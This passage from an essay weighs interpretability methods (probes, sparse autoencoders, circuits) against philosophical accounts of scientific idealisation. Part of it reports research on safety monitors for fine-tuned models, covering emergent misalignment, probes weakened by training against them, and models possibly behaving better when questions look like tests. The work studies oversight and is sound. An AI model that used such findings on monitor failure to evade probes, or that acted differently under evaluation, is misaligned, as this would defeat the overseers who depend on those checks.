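and everything perpendicular to $w$ stays as it was. Later layers can still use the remaining information to produce the same answer. A lower score therefore shows that one component has changed, which may or may not affect the behaviour.

Updating the probe meant running its labelled examples through the current model and adjusting the probe's weights to fit. With updated probes, harmfulness fell substantially, and a reasoning model's score on an honesty test rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. Many replies to harmful requests were disrupted text rather than refusals, and a low probe score would not distinguish the two.

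After this training, new linear probes detected harmful answers with AUC-ROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models. For dishonesty, the scores were almost unchanged at 0.98 to 0.99. New probes could also still detect harmfulness in models trained against frozen probes. Refitting a probe therefore makes it track the property again after its output has drifted. But refitting requires labelled examples, and these scores come from test examples of the same kind as the training examples. A refitted probe can still confuse alarming words with harm or miss a short request in a long prompt.

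### Using directions to detect a change in the model

Fixed directions can also help detect whether fine-tuning has made a model dangerous. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, sometimes makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Testing for it directly requires generating and grading many answers at every checkpoint.

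Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, propose a cheaper check based on seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, acceptance of correction, sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they average the original model's activations under instructions to show it, subtract the average under instructions to do the opposite, and scale the result to a direction $d_t$ of length one. At each checkpoint $k$ they run 115 neutral prompts and calculate

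$$\Delta s_t = \big(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\big)^\top d_t,$$

where $\bar h^{(k)}$ is the average activation at that checkpoint and $\bar h^{(0)}$ the average before fine-tuning. A statistical model then predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. It learns to do so from earlier fine-tuning runs whose answers another language model has graded.

Nghiem and colleagues called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. On 468 checkpoints from fine-tuning datasets new to the monitor, it missed 4 of 217 dangerous ones and raised 5 false alarms. With seven random directions, it missed 44% of the dangerous ones. The monitor's predictions also reflected more than how far the activations had moved. The researchers fine-tuned models on safe or dangerous answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The safe training moved Llama's activations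 72% as far as the dangerous training did, but the monitor's predicted rate of misalignment was only 21% as high.

The monitor works less well outside the conditions it was calibrated for. All the calibration runs used LoRA, and when training changed all the weights instead, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints, because the activations moved as far in ten steps as they had in about sixty with LoRA. It missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied without adjustment to a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, but only 16% after calibration on that model. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, probably because it measures movement away from the starting point. It gives little advance warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the 6% line in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four.

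Other methods of detecting drift need neither traits nor labels. Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, runs a set of prompts through two versions of a model, measures the distance between each pair of prompts' activations in each version, and computes the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. Drift is one minus this correlation. Across 23 pairs of base and chat models, drift averaged 25.1% by this method and 12.9% by centred kernel alignment (CKA), a standard similarity measure.

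A measure that gives higher readings isn't necessarily better. When Raju added noise to the activations of 26 text models, both measures tracked the loss of accuracy almost equally well, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.94. The new measure reached its 5% alarm level at slightly less noise than CKA in 19 of the models and at the same noise level in the rest. It gave false alarms in about 7% of stable cases, similar to CKA, while a measure based on the best-fitting rotation between the two versions gave them in roughly 40%.

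These measures summarise the whole activation space, so they can't show whether a particular probe still works. Shire and Kim found a CKA of at least 0.993 at every layer they compared between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, yet the probe's false alarms more than tripled. Angles between activations stay the same if every activation rotates together. Comparing all the pairwise angles in two models would therefore show no drift if the models differed only by a rotation, though a rotation was enough to make McCann's SAE useless on another copy of Pythia-70M.

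### Has the model changed, or the instrument?

Trait-space monitoring measures a changing model along directions taken from the original model. After fine-tuning, a lower reading on the honesty direction could mean that the model is less honest or that it now represents honesty differently. A rotation of 35°, the largest that Tsatsos measured, would alone cut the reading to 82% of its former value. Feature drift makes readings even harder to interpret, because the same direction may become active on different inputs.

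Nghiem and colleagues avoid part of this circularity by treating the seven directions only as coordinates. They assume that the pattern of movement still predicts bad behaviour as it did in the calibration runs, but not that the honesty direction still means honesty. But somebody has to check that assumption for each new model or training method by grading answers, which does not depend on any direction inside the model.

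Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tries to make such behavioural tests precise enough to detect small changes in a model. The questions cover self-interest, acceptance of human oversight and harmful requests, and another language model grades the answers. Kaplan first compared two sets of answers from the same unchanged model and, as expected, found no difference. Kaplan then fine-tuned models on medical advice with a known share of harmful examples, to find the smallest change the test could detect. It could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points.

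Kaplan then ran Nghiem and colleagues' published code on the same fine-tuned models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the internal readings and the answers shifted together as the share of harmful advice in the training data rose. In Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, the readings also moved steadily, but the answers looked no worse than after training on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. Below that share, a tester who judged by the answers alone would have found nothing wrong, and might have concluded that the readings had moved because the directions had lost their meaning. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose, closely matching the readings.

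Only a second behavioural test established that the internal readings had picked up a real change, which the model's default setting hid. The results of behavioural tests also depend on which questions they include. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not move even though two of them shifted clearly. A model might also behave better when a question looks like a test. Kaplan found that answers to the most test-like questions drifted no less than answers to the others, but could not rule this out.

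## When is a false simplification acceptable in science?

Probes, features and circuits all simplify the networks they describe, and researchers can usually find inputs or models for which the simplification is wrong. That alone doesn't discredit them, because scientists also rely on other descriptions they know to be false. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares the ideal gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. The gas law, which dates from 1834, treats a gas as particles that do not interact, and physicists still use it. The Dutch model ignored pollution that drifted more than 5 km from a road, and the government had to abandon that limit. Everyone involved knew that both simplifications were false, so something else must explain why only one was abandoned.

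### Leaving out and misstating

Philosophers of science use "abstraction" more narrowly than interpretability researchers do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* reports a view on which abstraction means leaving out some features of a system and saying only true things about the rest, as when a model gives the planets' positions over time and ignores their other properties. Idealisation means deliberately saying something false, such as that each planet is a perfect sphere. Sullivan's example is the map of the London Underground, which leaves out a great deal but also draws winding tunnels as straight lines.

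Some philosophers, including Nancy Cartwright and Uskali Mäki, hold instead that an abstraction can be false if it neglects a cause that has an effect. Suppose a physicist calculates how a ball falls and ignores air resistance. The same equations are true as an account of what gravity alone would do, but false as a prediction of where the ball will actually be in two seconds. Whether an omission counts as a falsehood can therefore depend on what somebody uses the model to claim.

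John Norton distinguishes approximation from idealisation. An approximation describes the real system inexactly, as when we say that a pendulum takes roughly two seconds to swing. An idealisation replaces the real system with an imaginary one, such as a pendulum with a weightless string, and we then have to work out which conclusions also hold for the real pendulum.

### Reasons to idealise

Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) defines idealisation as "the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories". It sorts idealisations by what the scientist aims for and how they would justify the distortion.

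Galilean idealisation simplifies a problem temporarily to make it easier to solve. Galileo wanted to know how bodies fall when nothing resists them. He had no vacuum, so he studied the case with the least resistance he could arrange and assumed that it was close enough. Such a simplification is justified only until mathematicians or computers can handle the complications it leaves out.

Minimalist idealisation explains a phenomenon by keeping only the causes that make a difference to it. Faster computers don't make it obsolete, because adding the other causes would only obscure the ones that matter.

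In multiple-models idealisation, scientists use several models that contradict one another, because no single model can do everything they want. The US National Weather Service, for instance, found that it forecasts best with three models whose assumptions are incompatible.

The same equation can serve more than one of these aims. An engineer may use the ideal gas law because it takes one line to solve, and a teacher may use it to show what pressure depends on.

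Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, argue that biologists also idealise in a way that Weisberg's scheme leaves out. Their example is the Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price devised to explain why animals of one species rarely fight to the death. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured. A dove makes a display and retreats if the other animal attacks. Winning is worth $V$ in reproductive success and an injury costs $C$, which is larger. If a share $x$ of the population are hawks, the average payoffs are

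$$\text{hawk: } \tfrac{x}{2}(V-C) + (1-x)V, \qquad \text{dove: } \tfrac{1-x}{2}V,$$

and they are equal when $x = V/C$. With $V = 2$ and $C = 10$, a fifth of the animals are hawks, so only 4% of encounters are between two hawks.

The population in this model is infinite, reproduces asexually and pairs off at random. Maynard Smith and Price wanted to show that selection acting on individuals could produce restraint, which biologists had commonly explained as a benefit to the species. They did not mean the model to describe any real species. Rohwer and Rice conclude that a model can help to explain a pattern without explaining any actual case. It would be unwise to use this model to predict how often red deer fight, but its failure to do so is not a fair criticism of it.

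### Which causes make a difference?

Minimalist idealisation requires a way to tell which causes matter, and Michael Strevens proposes a test. A scientist starts with a set of statements about causes that together entail the event to be explained, then deletes one statement or makes it less specific. If the set still entails the event, the deleted detail was not a difference-maker. The scientist repeats this until no more detail can be removed without losing the entailment.

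Suppose a red ball weighing 410 grams hits a window at 11 metres per second and breaks it. An explanation of why the window broke can leave out the ball's colour. It can't leave out the mass and speed entirely, but it can describe them less precisely, since any ball with enough momentum would have broken the glass. Which details matter depends on the question, because the exact speed makes no difference to whether the window breaks but does affect where the splinters land.

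Strevens argues that an idealised model consists of the factors that make a difference to the phenomenon being explained, plus some deliberate falsehoods that indicate which factors don't. Rohwer and Rice give his example of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas at constant temperature. One way to derive the law is to assume that the molecules never collide. Real molecules do collide, but at low pressure an account that included the collisions would make the same prediction.

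Collisions do matter for explaining how the same gas reaches equilibrium. Without some interaction between its molecules, the gas could not reach equilibrium and would have no well-defined temperature or pressure. Someone who assumes that the molecules never interact can calculate the pressure correctly but can't explain how the gas came to have one.

### Carbon dioxide in two containers

The ideal gas law gives the pressure $P$ of $n$ moles of gas at temperature $T$ in a volume $V$ as

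$$P = \frac{nRT}{V},$$

where $R$ is a constant. The van der Waals equation adds two corrections:

$$P = \frac{nRT}{V - nb} - \frac{an^2}{V^2}.$$

The constant $b$ allows for the space that the molecules take up, which raises the pressure. The constant $a$ allows for their attraction to one another, which lowers it. For carbon dioxide, $a$ is about 3.59 and $b$ about 0.0427, with volumes in litres and pressures in atmospheres. One mole at 300 K (27 °C) gives these results:

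| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation | Excess of the ideal figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6 litres | 1.001 atm | 0.997 atm | 0.4% |
| 0.5 litres | 49.2 atm | 39.5 atm | 25% |

In the small container, correcting for the molecules' size raises the pressure from 49.2 to 53.8 atmospheres, and correcting for their attraction then lowers it by 14.4. In the large container, both corrections are well under 1%.

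For a fairly thin gas, the van der Waals equation for one mole simplifies to

$$\frac{PV}{RT} \approx 1 + \frac{1}{V}\left(b - \frac{a}{RT}\right) = 1 - \frac{0.103}{V} \quad \text{at 300 K}.$$

This formula shows where the ideal law is accurate enough to use. If a purpose tolerates an error of 1%, the law can be used down to a volume of about 10 litres, where the pressure is 2.4 atmospheres. If it tolerates 5%, the limit is about 2 litres, where the pressure is 12 atmospheres. A simplification's domain of validity is the range of conditions in which it is accurate enough for its purpose, so here a change of purpose moves the boundary by a factor of five.

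The formula also shows whether the ideal gas law overestimates or underestimates the pressure. At 300 K it overestimates it, so an engineer who uses the law to design a tank will make the tank stronger than necessary. At high enough temperatures the bracket becomes positive and the law underestimates the pressure, so the same calculation could make the tank too weak. For carbon dioxide, the van der Waals equation predicts this change at about 1,025 K, but the measured temperature is closer to 715 K. The van der Waals equation is also an idealisation, and it is less accurate at high temperatures than near room temperature.

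Physicists can explain why both equations work where they do. From statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of a gas from that of its molecules, they obtain a series

$$\frac{PV}{RT} = 1 + \frac{B}{V} + \frac{C}{V^2} + \cdots,$$

in which $B$ comes from interactions between pairs of molecules, $C$ from groups of three, and so on. As the volume grows, every term after the 1 shrinks towards zero and leaves the ideal law. This satisfies a condition that Ronald Laymon set for idealisations of this kind: the closer a real system comes to the ideal conditions, the closer its behaviour must come to the ideal behaviour.

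The ideal gas law can't answer some questions at all, such as when a gas will condense. Carbon dioxide at 300 K starts to turn liquid at a little under 70 atmospheres, but an ideal gas never condenses at any pressure. Attraction between the molecules makes the liquid possible, even though it barely affects the pressure in the large container.

### Road pollution that ended at 5 km

The Dutch government had to work out how much nitrogen a motorway extension near Arnhem would add to protected nature areas. Its official calculator used one model for road traffic, which only counted deposits within 5 km of the road, and another for farms and other sources, which had no distance limit. The government told the Tweede Kamer (2020), the lower house of parliament, that the 5 km limit did not rule out deposits from traffic further away.

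Sullivan describes the limit as a way to save computation. In court, the minister instead argued that nobody could meaningfully trace a deposit beyond 5 km to an individual project. The Raad van State (2021), the country's highest administrative court, did not accept this. The law allowed such a calculator only if its results were complete and precise enough to remove reasonable scientific doubt about the effect on the protected areas. Much of the affected traffic was more than 5 km from those areas, so the calculation left out its nitrogen. The minister had not explained why tracing was possible at greater distances for other sources, and had given no figures showing that the benefits of the limit outweighed the loss.

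The judges found that nobody had shown the missing nitrogen to be unimportant, not that the amount was large. Distance alone doesn't show that it is unimportant, because the area between 5 and 25 km from a point is 24 times the area within 5 km, and thin deposits over so much land can add up. The limit also applied to only one side of a comparison, and Sullivan reports that it put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms.

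The government then replaced this limit with another false one, counting deposits from every source up to 25 km away, which is further than before for roads and less far for farms. The Raad van State (2023) approved the new limit. The government's experts had set three requirements for a model: its theory must be valid for the intended use, its results must have been tested against measurements, and its uncertainty must stay within accepted bounds. They argued that the pollution model met these requirements up to about 25 km. The model assumes that the weather stays constant for about an hour, in which time air in the Netherlands typically travels 10 to 25 km. Researchers had tested models of this type on individual sources at most 20 km away, and usually only up to about 1 km. The experts thought that beyond 25 km the results for one source were probably uncertain by more than a factor of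 two.

The same model, with no distance limit, is suitable for calculating the national total. If $N$ equal sources have independent random errors of relative size $\sigma$, the relative error of their sum is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

With 10,000 sources and a typical error of 100% in each, the total is off by only about 1% because the errors mostly cancel. A permit concerns one project, so no other errors offset the error in its estimate. The environmental groups that brought the case argued that a model with accurate totals must also be accurate for each source, but the court rejected that inference.

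The case for the 25 km limit is still weaker than the case for the ideal gas law. Independent advisers to the court concluded that the evidence permitted such a limit but did not show that it was scientifically necessary. The national health institute, RIVM, had found no single distance at which a deposit stops being traceable to its source. Ignoring deposits can only lower a project's total, but nobody can calculate by how much, whereas a physicist can calculate the ideal gas law's error for carbon dioxide. The court's answer was partly legal, that deposits beyond 25 km still count towards the national total and the state has a separate duty to protect nature areas from that total.

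### Does the falsehood itself contribute anything?

In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), Cartwright questions how far even the best-tested laws apply outside the laboratory. She argues that the law of gravitation, read as a description of how bodies behave, is false of any body that also carries an electric charge. Such laws hold in special arrangements, like a shielded experiment or a planetary system with little to disturb it. The usual reply is that gravity still acts on the charged body, and physicists simply add the electric force. Cartwright answers that in most real situations nobody has a rule for adding up the causes. The disagreement is over whether a law's success in contrived conditions is evidence about all conditions or only about similar ones. If Cartwright is right, a law needs fresh evidence in each new kind of setting.

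Catherine Elgin is more accepting of falsehoods. In *True Enough* (2017), she says that the ideal gas model is not strictly true of any real gas, but is valuable because it shares important features with real gases and makes them easy to see. *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (Elgin, 2022) goes further, arguing that scientists should neglect some features because too much information hides the patterns they are looking for. But she still requires a theory to remain "tethered to the phenomena" and to have testable consequences.

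Angela Potochnik also thinks that idealisations can have value in their own right when they help people understand something, even if they make an account less accurate. She thinks they are often permanent. A physicist can use the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation for the same gas, although the first assumes that the molecules don't attract each other and the second assumes that they do. Neither is an unfinished version of the other, and each shows a pattern that somebody has reason to care about.

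Critics reply that any understanding comes from what is true in the model. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* argues that the false parts have only instrumental value. In the case of the gas law, the true statement "Interactions change the pressure in this container by less than 1%" gives an engineer everything that the fiction of non-interacting molecules was supposed to convey. Sullivan accepts that physicists can show without the fiction that interactions are irrelevant. She would keep it anyway, because the factors that make a difference are easier to see in the simple law than in the full series.

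The critics' reply works less well where nobody can state the true part separately. Collin Rice's *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes the standard defence of idealisations as an attempt to show, usually one at a time, that each distorts only something irrelevant. Rice's *Models Don’t Decompose That Way* argues that many models do not divide into accurate and inaccurate parts. Their assumptions together misrepresent most of the system, and scientists accept this because it lets them use mathematics that would not otherwise apply. On this view, such a model is connected to the world because systems with very different details can behave alike on a large scale, as many do near a phase transition. Other philosophers doubt that such a model can explain anything unless it shares some features with the real system.

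### Conditions for relying on an idealisation

On all these accounts, whether an idealisation is acceptable depends on its purpose, and convenience alone does not justify a falsehood. Some evidence is also necessary, although the Hawk-Dove game needs less than a pollution permit does because the game supports only a claim about what is possible. Using an idealisation for prediction also requires knowing the conditions in which it works. Cartwright would limit those conditions the most, to arrangements like the ones already tested.

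Strevens holds that a simplification may be false only about things that make no difference to what is being explained. Rice thinks that many successful models fail this condition. If he is right, researchers who check a model's assumptions one by one could reject a model that works or miss a fault that comes from two assumptions together.

Philosophers also disagree about whether it must be possible to remove a false simplification, or idealisation, from a model. Ernan McMullin thought it should be, at least in principle and with guidance from theory, because that would show that the model is approximately true. Potochnik sees no such need. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan, in *Deidealization*, use examples from economics to argue that removing an idealisation takes more than reversing the steps that introduced it. In some physical models, removing an idealisation would dismantle the whole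 model.

Luo and Chua (2026) take a middle position. They think philosophers have set an unrealistically high standard for removing idealisations, and that physicists check idealisations less strictly, by working within a model, comparing it with another model, and taking measurements. For the gas law, those checks could mean adding terms to the series, comparing the result with the van der Waals equation, and measuring the pressure in the tank.

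This seems the most useful version of the condition for anyone who has to act on a model. A permanent idealisation can be acceptable, but its user needs an estimate of the error that does not depend on the idealisation. Measurements can provide that estimate even when there is no better theory, but only within the range they cover. For a single source of nitrogen in the Netherlands, that range was 20 km.

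## Are explanations of neural networks idealisations of this kind?

An engineer who uses the ideal gas law can estimate its error, but people who rely on an explanation of an AI model usually can't estimate the explanation's error. Banks, hospitals and courts use black boxes, which are models too complicated or too secret for anyone to follow. Researchers in explainable AI often explain such a model by building a second, simpler model that gives mostly the same outputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that these explanations "must be wrong", because people could use an explanation that matched the original perfectly in place of the original.

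Rudin says that if an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, so nobody can trust them or the model. This is right if nobody knows which tenth are incorrect. But suppose an explanation of a lending model disagrees with it on 100 of 1,000 applications, and all 100 come from the 200 applicants who are self-employed. The explanation is useless for the self-employed but agrees with the model on the other 800 applicants, and a lender who knows this can still use it for them.

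A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that an explanation can reproduce most of a model's predictions and still be false about how the model makes them. For example, a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again may use age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the data, an explanation based on race could still match most of the predictions. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica mistook an explanation of this kind for how the model works when it accused COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, of depending on race. Rudin would call such explanations "summaries of predictions", and would rather replace black boxes with models that need no explanation. Three rules based on age and past crimes predicted arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information.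 Nobody has a substitute like that for a language model, so we still have to choose between imperfect explanations.

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare simplified models of AI systems with scientific models. Newtonian physics is good enough for most engineering, and engineers know that it fails at very large and very small scales. Anyone who relies on a simplified model needs to know where it is accurate, where it fails and where its behaviour is uncertain. Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that researchers in explainable AI generally avoid finding out these limits.

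Many of these simplifications are linear, meaning that they give each input a fixed weight. Suppose a model's output is $x^2$ and the current input is 3. The best linear approximation there has a slope of 6. It predicts 9.6 for an input of 3.1, where the true output is 9.61, but 27 for an input of 6, where the true output is 36. Someone who knows the formula can work out that the error is the square of the distance from 3, but the user of a black box sees only the slope. Fixed weights also can't represent an input whose effect depends on another input. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of a person who will believe that a creature is a spider only if it has both eight legs and no wings, so neither fact has a weight of its own.

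Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, accepts the comparison with scientific models but takes it as a reason to build more simplified models, whereas Mittelstadt and colleagues take it as a reason to develop explanations more like the ones people give each other, in which the listener can ask questions and contest the answer. Philosophers have traditionally required an explanation to be true, which Páez thinks is impossible for the decisions of a deep network, but understanding can come from a theory that is strictly false. An engineer can use Newtonian physics, for example, to understand why a bridge collapsed. Páez still requires a simplified model to be as faithful as possible and its limits to be disclosed, so the two sides agree on what users need to know.

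One of Páez's premises is that nobody can trace a network's successes and failures to particular paths through its hidden layers. This is less plausible now that Wang and colleagues have done so, at least in part, for GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. For some behaviours, then, researchers can reasonably try for an explanation that is true as well as helpful.

The philosopher Will Fleisher defends a method called LIME, which explains a single decision by varying the input and fitting a linear model to the results. As Sullivan describes the argument, methods like LIME are minimalist idealisations because they simplify, identify difference-makers and concentrate on one causal pattern. If so, LIME can help people understand a network even though the linear model is nothing like the network's computation. Sullivan replies that Fleisher has shown what these methods are meant to do, but not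 that they do it.

### A test for successful idealisation

Sullivan's own framework is a series of checks, starting with the purpose of the explanation. A rejected loan applicant may want to know why the bank's model rejected them, or what they could change to be approved. If the applicant's age made the biggest difference, an honest explanation has to mention it, but useful advice has to leave it out because the applicant can't change it. A list of factors that omits age could therefore be good advice but a deceptive explanation. Advice also has to allow for how the factors affect one another in the applicant's life, which an explanation of the model can ignore.

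The next check is on the practice, meaning the kind of idealisation and what justifies it. Sullivan assumes for the sake of argument that explainable AI practises minimalist idealisation, since its methods are meant to pick out what mattered to a decision. Each practice has ideals, here simplicity and isolating difference-makers, and researchers need rules that turn those ideals into tests. Finally, Sullivan considers how users see the result. Physicists know what the gas law leaves out, but a loan applicant may not know that an explanation leaves anything out. Even a technically sound method can mislead if a company shows people whichever of several explanations they will find most agreeable. An idealisation succeeds only if it meets the standard at every stage and the stages fit together.

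Sullivan proposes three possible rules. Let $b$ be the black-box model and $e$ the explanation. The "map" rule requires the same output on every input $x$:

$$\forall x \quad b(x) = e(x).$$

The "elimination" rule concerns the inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant. If $X$ is the full set of input features and $I_e$ is the set that $e$ calls irrelevant, removing any selection $Y$ from $I_e$ must leave the model's decision unchanged:

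$$\forall Y \subseteq I_e \quad b(X - Y) = b(X).$$

It matters that the rule covers every selection. Suppose a lending model approves anyone with a high income or large savings, and an applicant has both. Removing either one leaves the decision unchanged, so a researcher who tested them only separately might call both irrelevant, even though removing them together reverses the decision.

The "prob" rule relaxes either of the others by requiring only that it hold with a probability above some threshold $t$:

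$$\forall x \quad P\big(\mathrm{rule}(x)\big) > t.$$

Sullivan finds that LIME and SHAP fail as minimalist idealisations. (SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for a decision among the inputs.) Neither satisfies the map rule. In one comparison, even the best method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time. Sullivan thinks a more lenient, probabilistic rule could suit an engineer looking for bugs. But a threshold of 0.8 may be too low for someone who wants the actual reason for a decision.

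Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested the elimination rule on these methods. The indirect evidence was unfavourable, because other researchers had hidden a model's most important input from both LIME and SHAP. In such cases an explanation can match the model's outputs well and still misidentify what they depend on, so Sullivan suggested that minimalist idealisation may require both rules.

One remedy is to use several methods with different weaknesses instead of relying on one. Attacks designed to fool LIME did not work on SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME. But someone would have to decide how to combine conflicting explanations, and seeing several at once may confuse non-specialists. Sullivan also warns against defending a failed method by claiming that it uses a new kind of idealisation. The new kind would also need to be justified.

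### Do circuits and SAE features pass?

Sullivan applies the rules to methods that explain decisions in terms of their inputs, and does not discuss circuits or SAEs. The analysis below extends Sullivan's rules to a network's internals by letting $X$ stand for the network's components and $I_e$ for the components that the explanation leaves out.

The main test of the Mary and John circuit resembles the elimination rule. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 118 attention heads outside the circuit with averages, and the model kept 87% of its logit difference. But they removed these heads all at once, while the rule covers all $2^{118}$ (about $3 \times 10^{35}$) selections of them. The other selections matter because the omitted heads can cancel each other out. If one head adds 2 to the logit difference and another subtracts 2, removing both has no effect, but removing only one changes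 it by 2. Nobody can test every selection, but a random sample would reveal some of these cases.

Whether the circuit passes also depends on what counts as the same output. A user who cares only about which name scores higher could accept a circuit that reproduces 87% rather than 100% of the model's logit difference, whenever the order stays the same. Removing a head can also mean different things, and Miller and colleagues found that the choice of ablation can greatly change a circuit's score.

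Ablating all the name mover heads lowers the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads take over. Under the elimination rule, anyone who tolerates a 5% change could therefore call the name movers irrelevant, even though they normally copy the name. Strevens's procedure can avoid this result because it allows a scientist to make a statement less specific instead of deleting it. "Some group of heads at the end of the sentence copies the name" is true whether the name movers or their backups copy it. But this statement is less helpful to an engineer who needs to know which heads to monitor.

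The map rule compares a circuit running on its own with the whole network. The certified circuits that Anani and colleagues tested on ImageNet-A fail it badly. The circuits were 94% accurate and the full network was 7% accurate, so their outputs must have differed on at least 87% of the images.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is close to a probabilistic rule, with swaps in place of ordinary inputs. A network with fixed weights always computes the same activations for the same input, so the output after any one swap either matches the explanation's prediction or doesn't. The probability has to come from how researchers choose the swaps. The imaginary digit adder had an IIA of 1.00 on sums without a carry and 0.82 overall. With a threshold of 0.9, its explanation would pass if researchers tested only sums without a carry and fail if they tested all the sums.

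An SAE divides an activation $a$ into its reconstruction $\hat a$ and an error $\varepsilon = a - \hat a$. An explanation that mentions only the SAE's features treats the error as irrelevant. The elimination test is to replace $a$ with $\hat a$ and see whether the output changes. For a small error, the change in an output measure $M$ is roughly

$$M(a) - M(\hat a) \approx w^\top \varepsilon,$$

where $w$ is the sensitivity of the output to each activation. Standard SAE training makes $\varepsilon$ short but takes no account of $w$. Suppose the activation is (10, 1) and the output is five times the second number. A reconstruction of (10, 0) loses only 1% of the squared length but lowers the output from 5 to 0. A reconstruction of (7, 1) loses 9% and changes nothing.

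The reconstruction error of Minder and colleagues' crosscoder, measured over whole replies, accounted for slightly more of the difference between a base model and its chat version than the crosscoder's entire dictionary did. The error was therefore a difference-maker, and the dictionary was not a good idealisation for explaining how the two models differ. It could still be a good idealisation for explaining some other behaviour, but someone would need to show that the error has no effect on that behaviour.

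### How close is the comparison with the gas law?

For a mole of carbon dioxide at a fixed temperature, the gas law's error depends only on the volume, so an engineer can say where the law is accurate to 1%. Prompts can't be ordered on a single scale like this. GPT-2 small nearly always failed when John handed over "the keys", and nothing in the circuit indicates that sentences about keys are further from the tested sentences than those about other objects. The best substitute for knowing in advance where an explanation holds is the method of Huang and colleagues, which checks whether the mechanism is present on each new input. It works only on tasks whose mechanism researchers have already found.

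Physicists can also derive the size of the gas law's error in advance from the forces between molecules. But no theory predicts how much of the logit difference a circuit will miss on a new kind of sentence. There are a few partial results, such as the formula for how much accuracy a probe loses when its direction rotates, but that formula assumes that the two classes form round clouds of equal size. Anyone with the weights can measure a circuit's error on a particular input by running the full network on it, but this doesn't show how large the error will be on new inputs.

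Corrections to the gas law come in a natural order, and in a thin gas each further term matters less. Researchers can correct a circuit by adding components to it, and if they add everything they get the network back. But no order guarantees steady improvement, because the effects of components don't simply add up. Let $E$ be the fall in the model's score when researchers ablate a set of heads. If either of two heads can do a job alone, then

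$$E(\{1\}) = E(\{2\}) = 0 \quad\text{but}\quad E(\{1,2\}) = 1.$$

A ranking by individual effect would put both heads last, although the network can't work with both removed. SAEs have a different problem. A larger SAE can reconstruct activations more accurately, but researchers train it from scratch rather than adding terms to the smaller one.

Idealisations are also supposed to be deliberate, as when a physicist decides to ignore the forces between molecules. Some distortions in interpretability are also deliberate, such as replacing the other heads' outputs with averages. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that anyone who trains an SAE assumes that features are linear directions and that few are active at once. Anyone who trains a TopK SAE also assumes that a feature is rarely both weak and important. Researchers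 who know they are making these assumptions can test them.

Other distortions are accidents of the method. The penalty in early crosscoders made many shared concepts look specific to the chat model, and researchers mistook some of these for effects of fine-tuning. This distortion was an error rather than an idealisation because nobody had chosen it. It could become an idealisation if researchers knew about it, kept it anyway and showed that it was harmless for their purpose.

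The last difference is that networks get updated. The attraction between carbon dioxide molecules doesn't change, so a constant measured in one laboratory can be used in any other. Fine-tuning changes the network itself, and feature drift can make an old label wrong, so an error estimate applies only to the weights it was measured on. A saved copy of those weights doesn't change, though, so a researcher could repeat today's experiment on exactly the same network in ten years.

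Interpretability researchers also have a large advantage over physicists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a researcher who has a network's weights to a physicist who can see, measure and move every atom at will. Physicists can't switch off the attraction between the molecules in a real tank to check that it makes no difference to the pressure, so they have to do that in theory. A researcher can switch off an attention head in a second and see what happens, which makes the elimination rule easier to apply to a network than to a gas.

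Repeating the same intervention on the same prompt, even a thousand times, adds no evidence about other prompts. Interventions can also create activations that no real input would produce. People outside the company that owns a commercial model usually have no access to its activations.

Overall, circuits and feature dictionaries are more like the Dutch pollution model than the gas law. Researchers know that these explanations are false in some respects and have tested them over a limited range, but can't calculate how large the error is outside that range. They therefore have to find out by experiment whether a particular explanation is a successful idealisation, and for most explanations they have done too few experiments to tell.

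### Is there a true explanation inside the network?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi would reject the comparison with idealisations. A network that performs well on examples outside its training data must have learned some regularity in that data. The computation that exploits this regularity exists whether or not anybody describes it, and they regard it as an implicit explanation of the network's behaviour that researchers can extract. They call the ideal description of this computation the "ur-explanation". Nothing inside a gas computes the gas law, but a network trained to add numbers may really be carrying out a method of addition. If it is, a researcher who accepts a useful but false description has stopped looking for that method too early.

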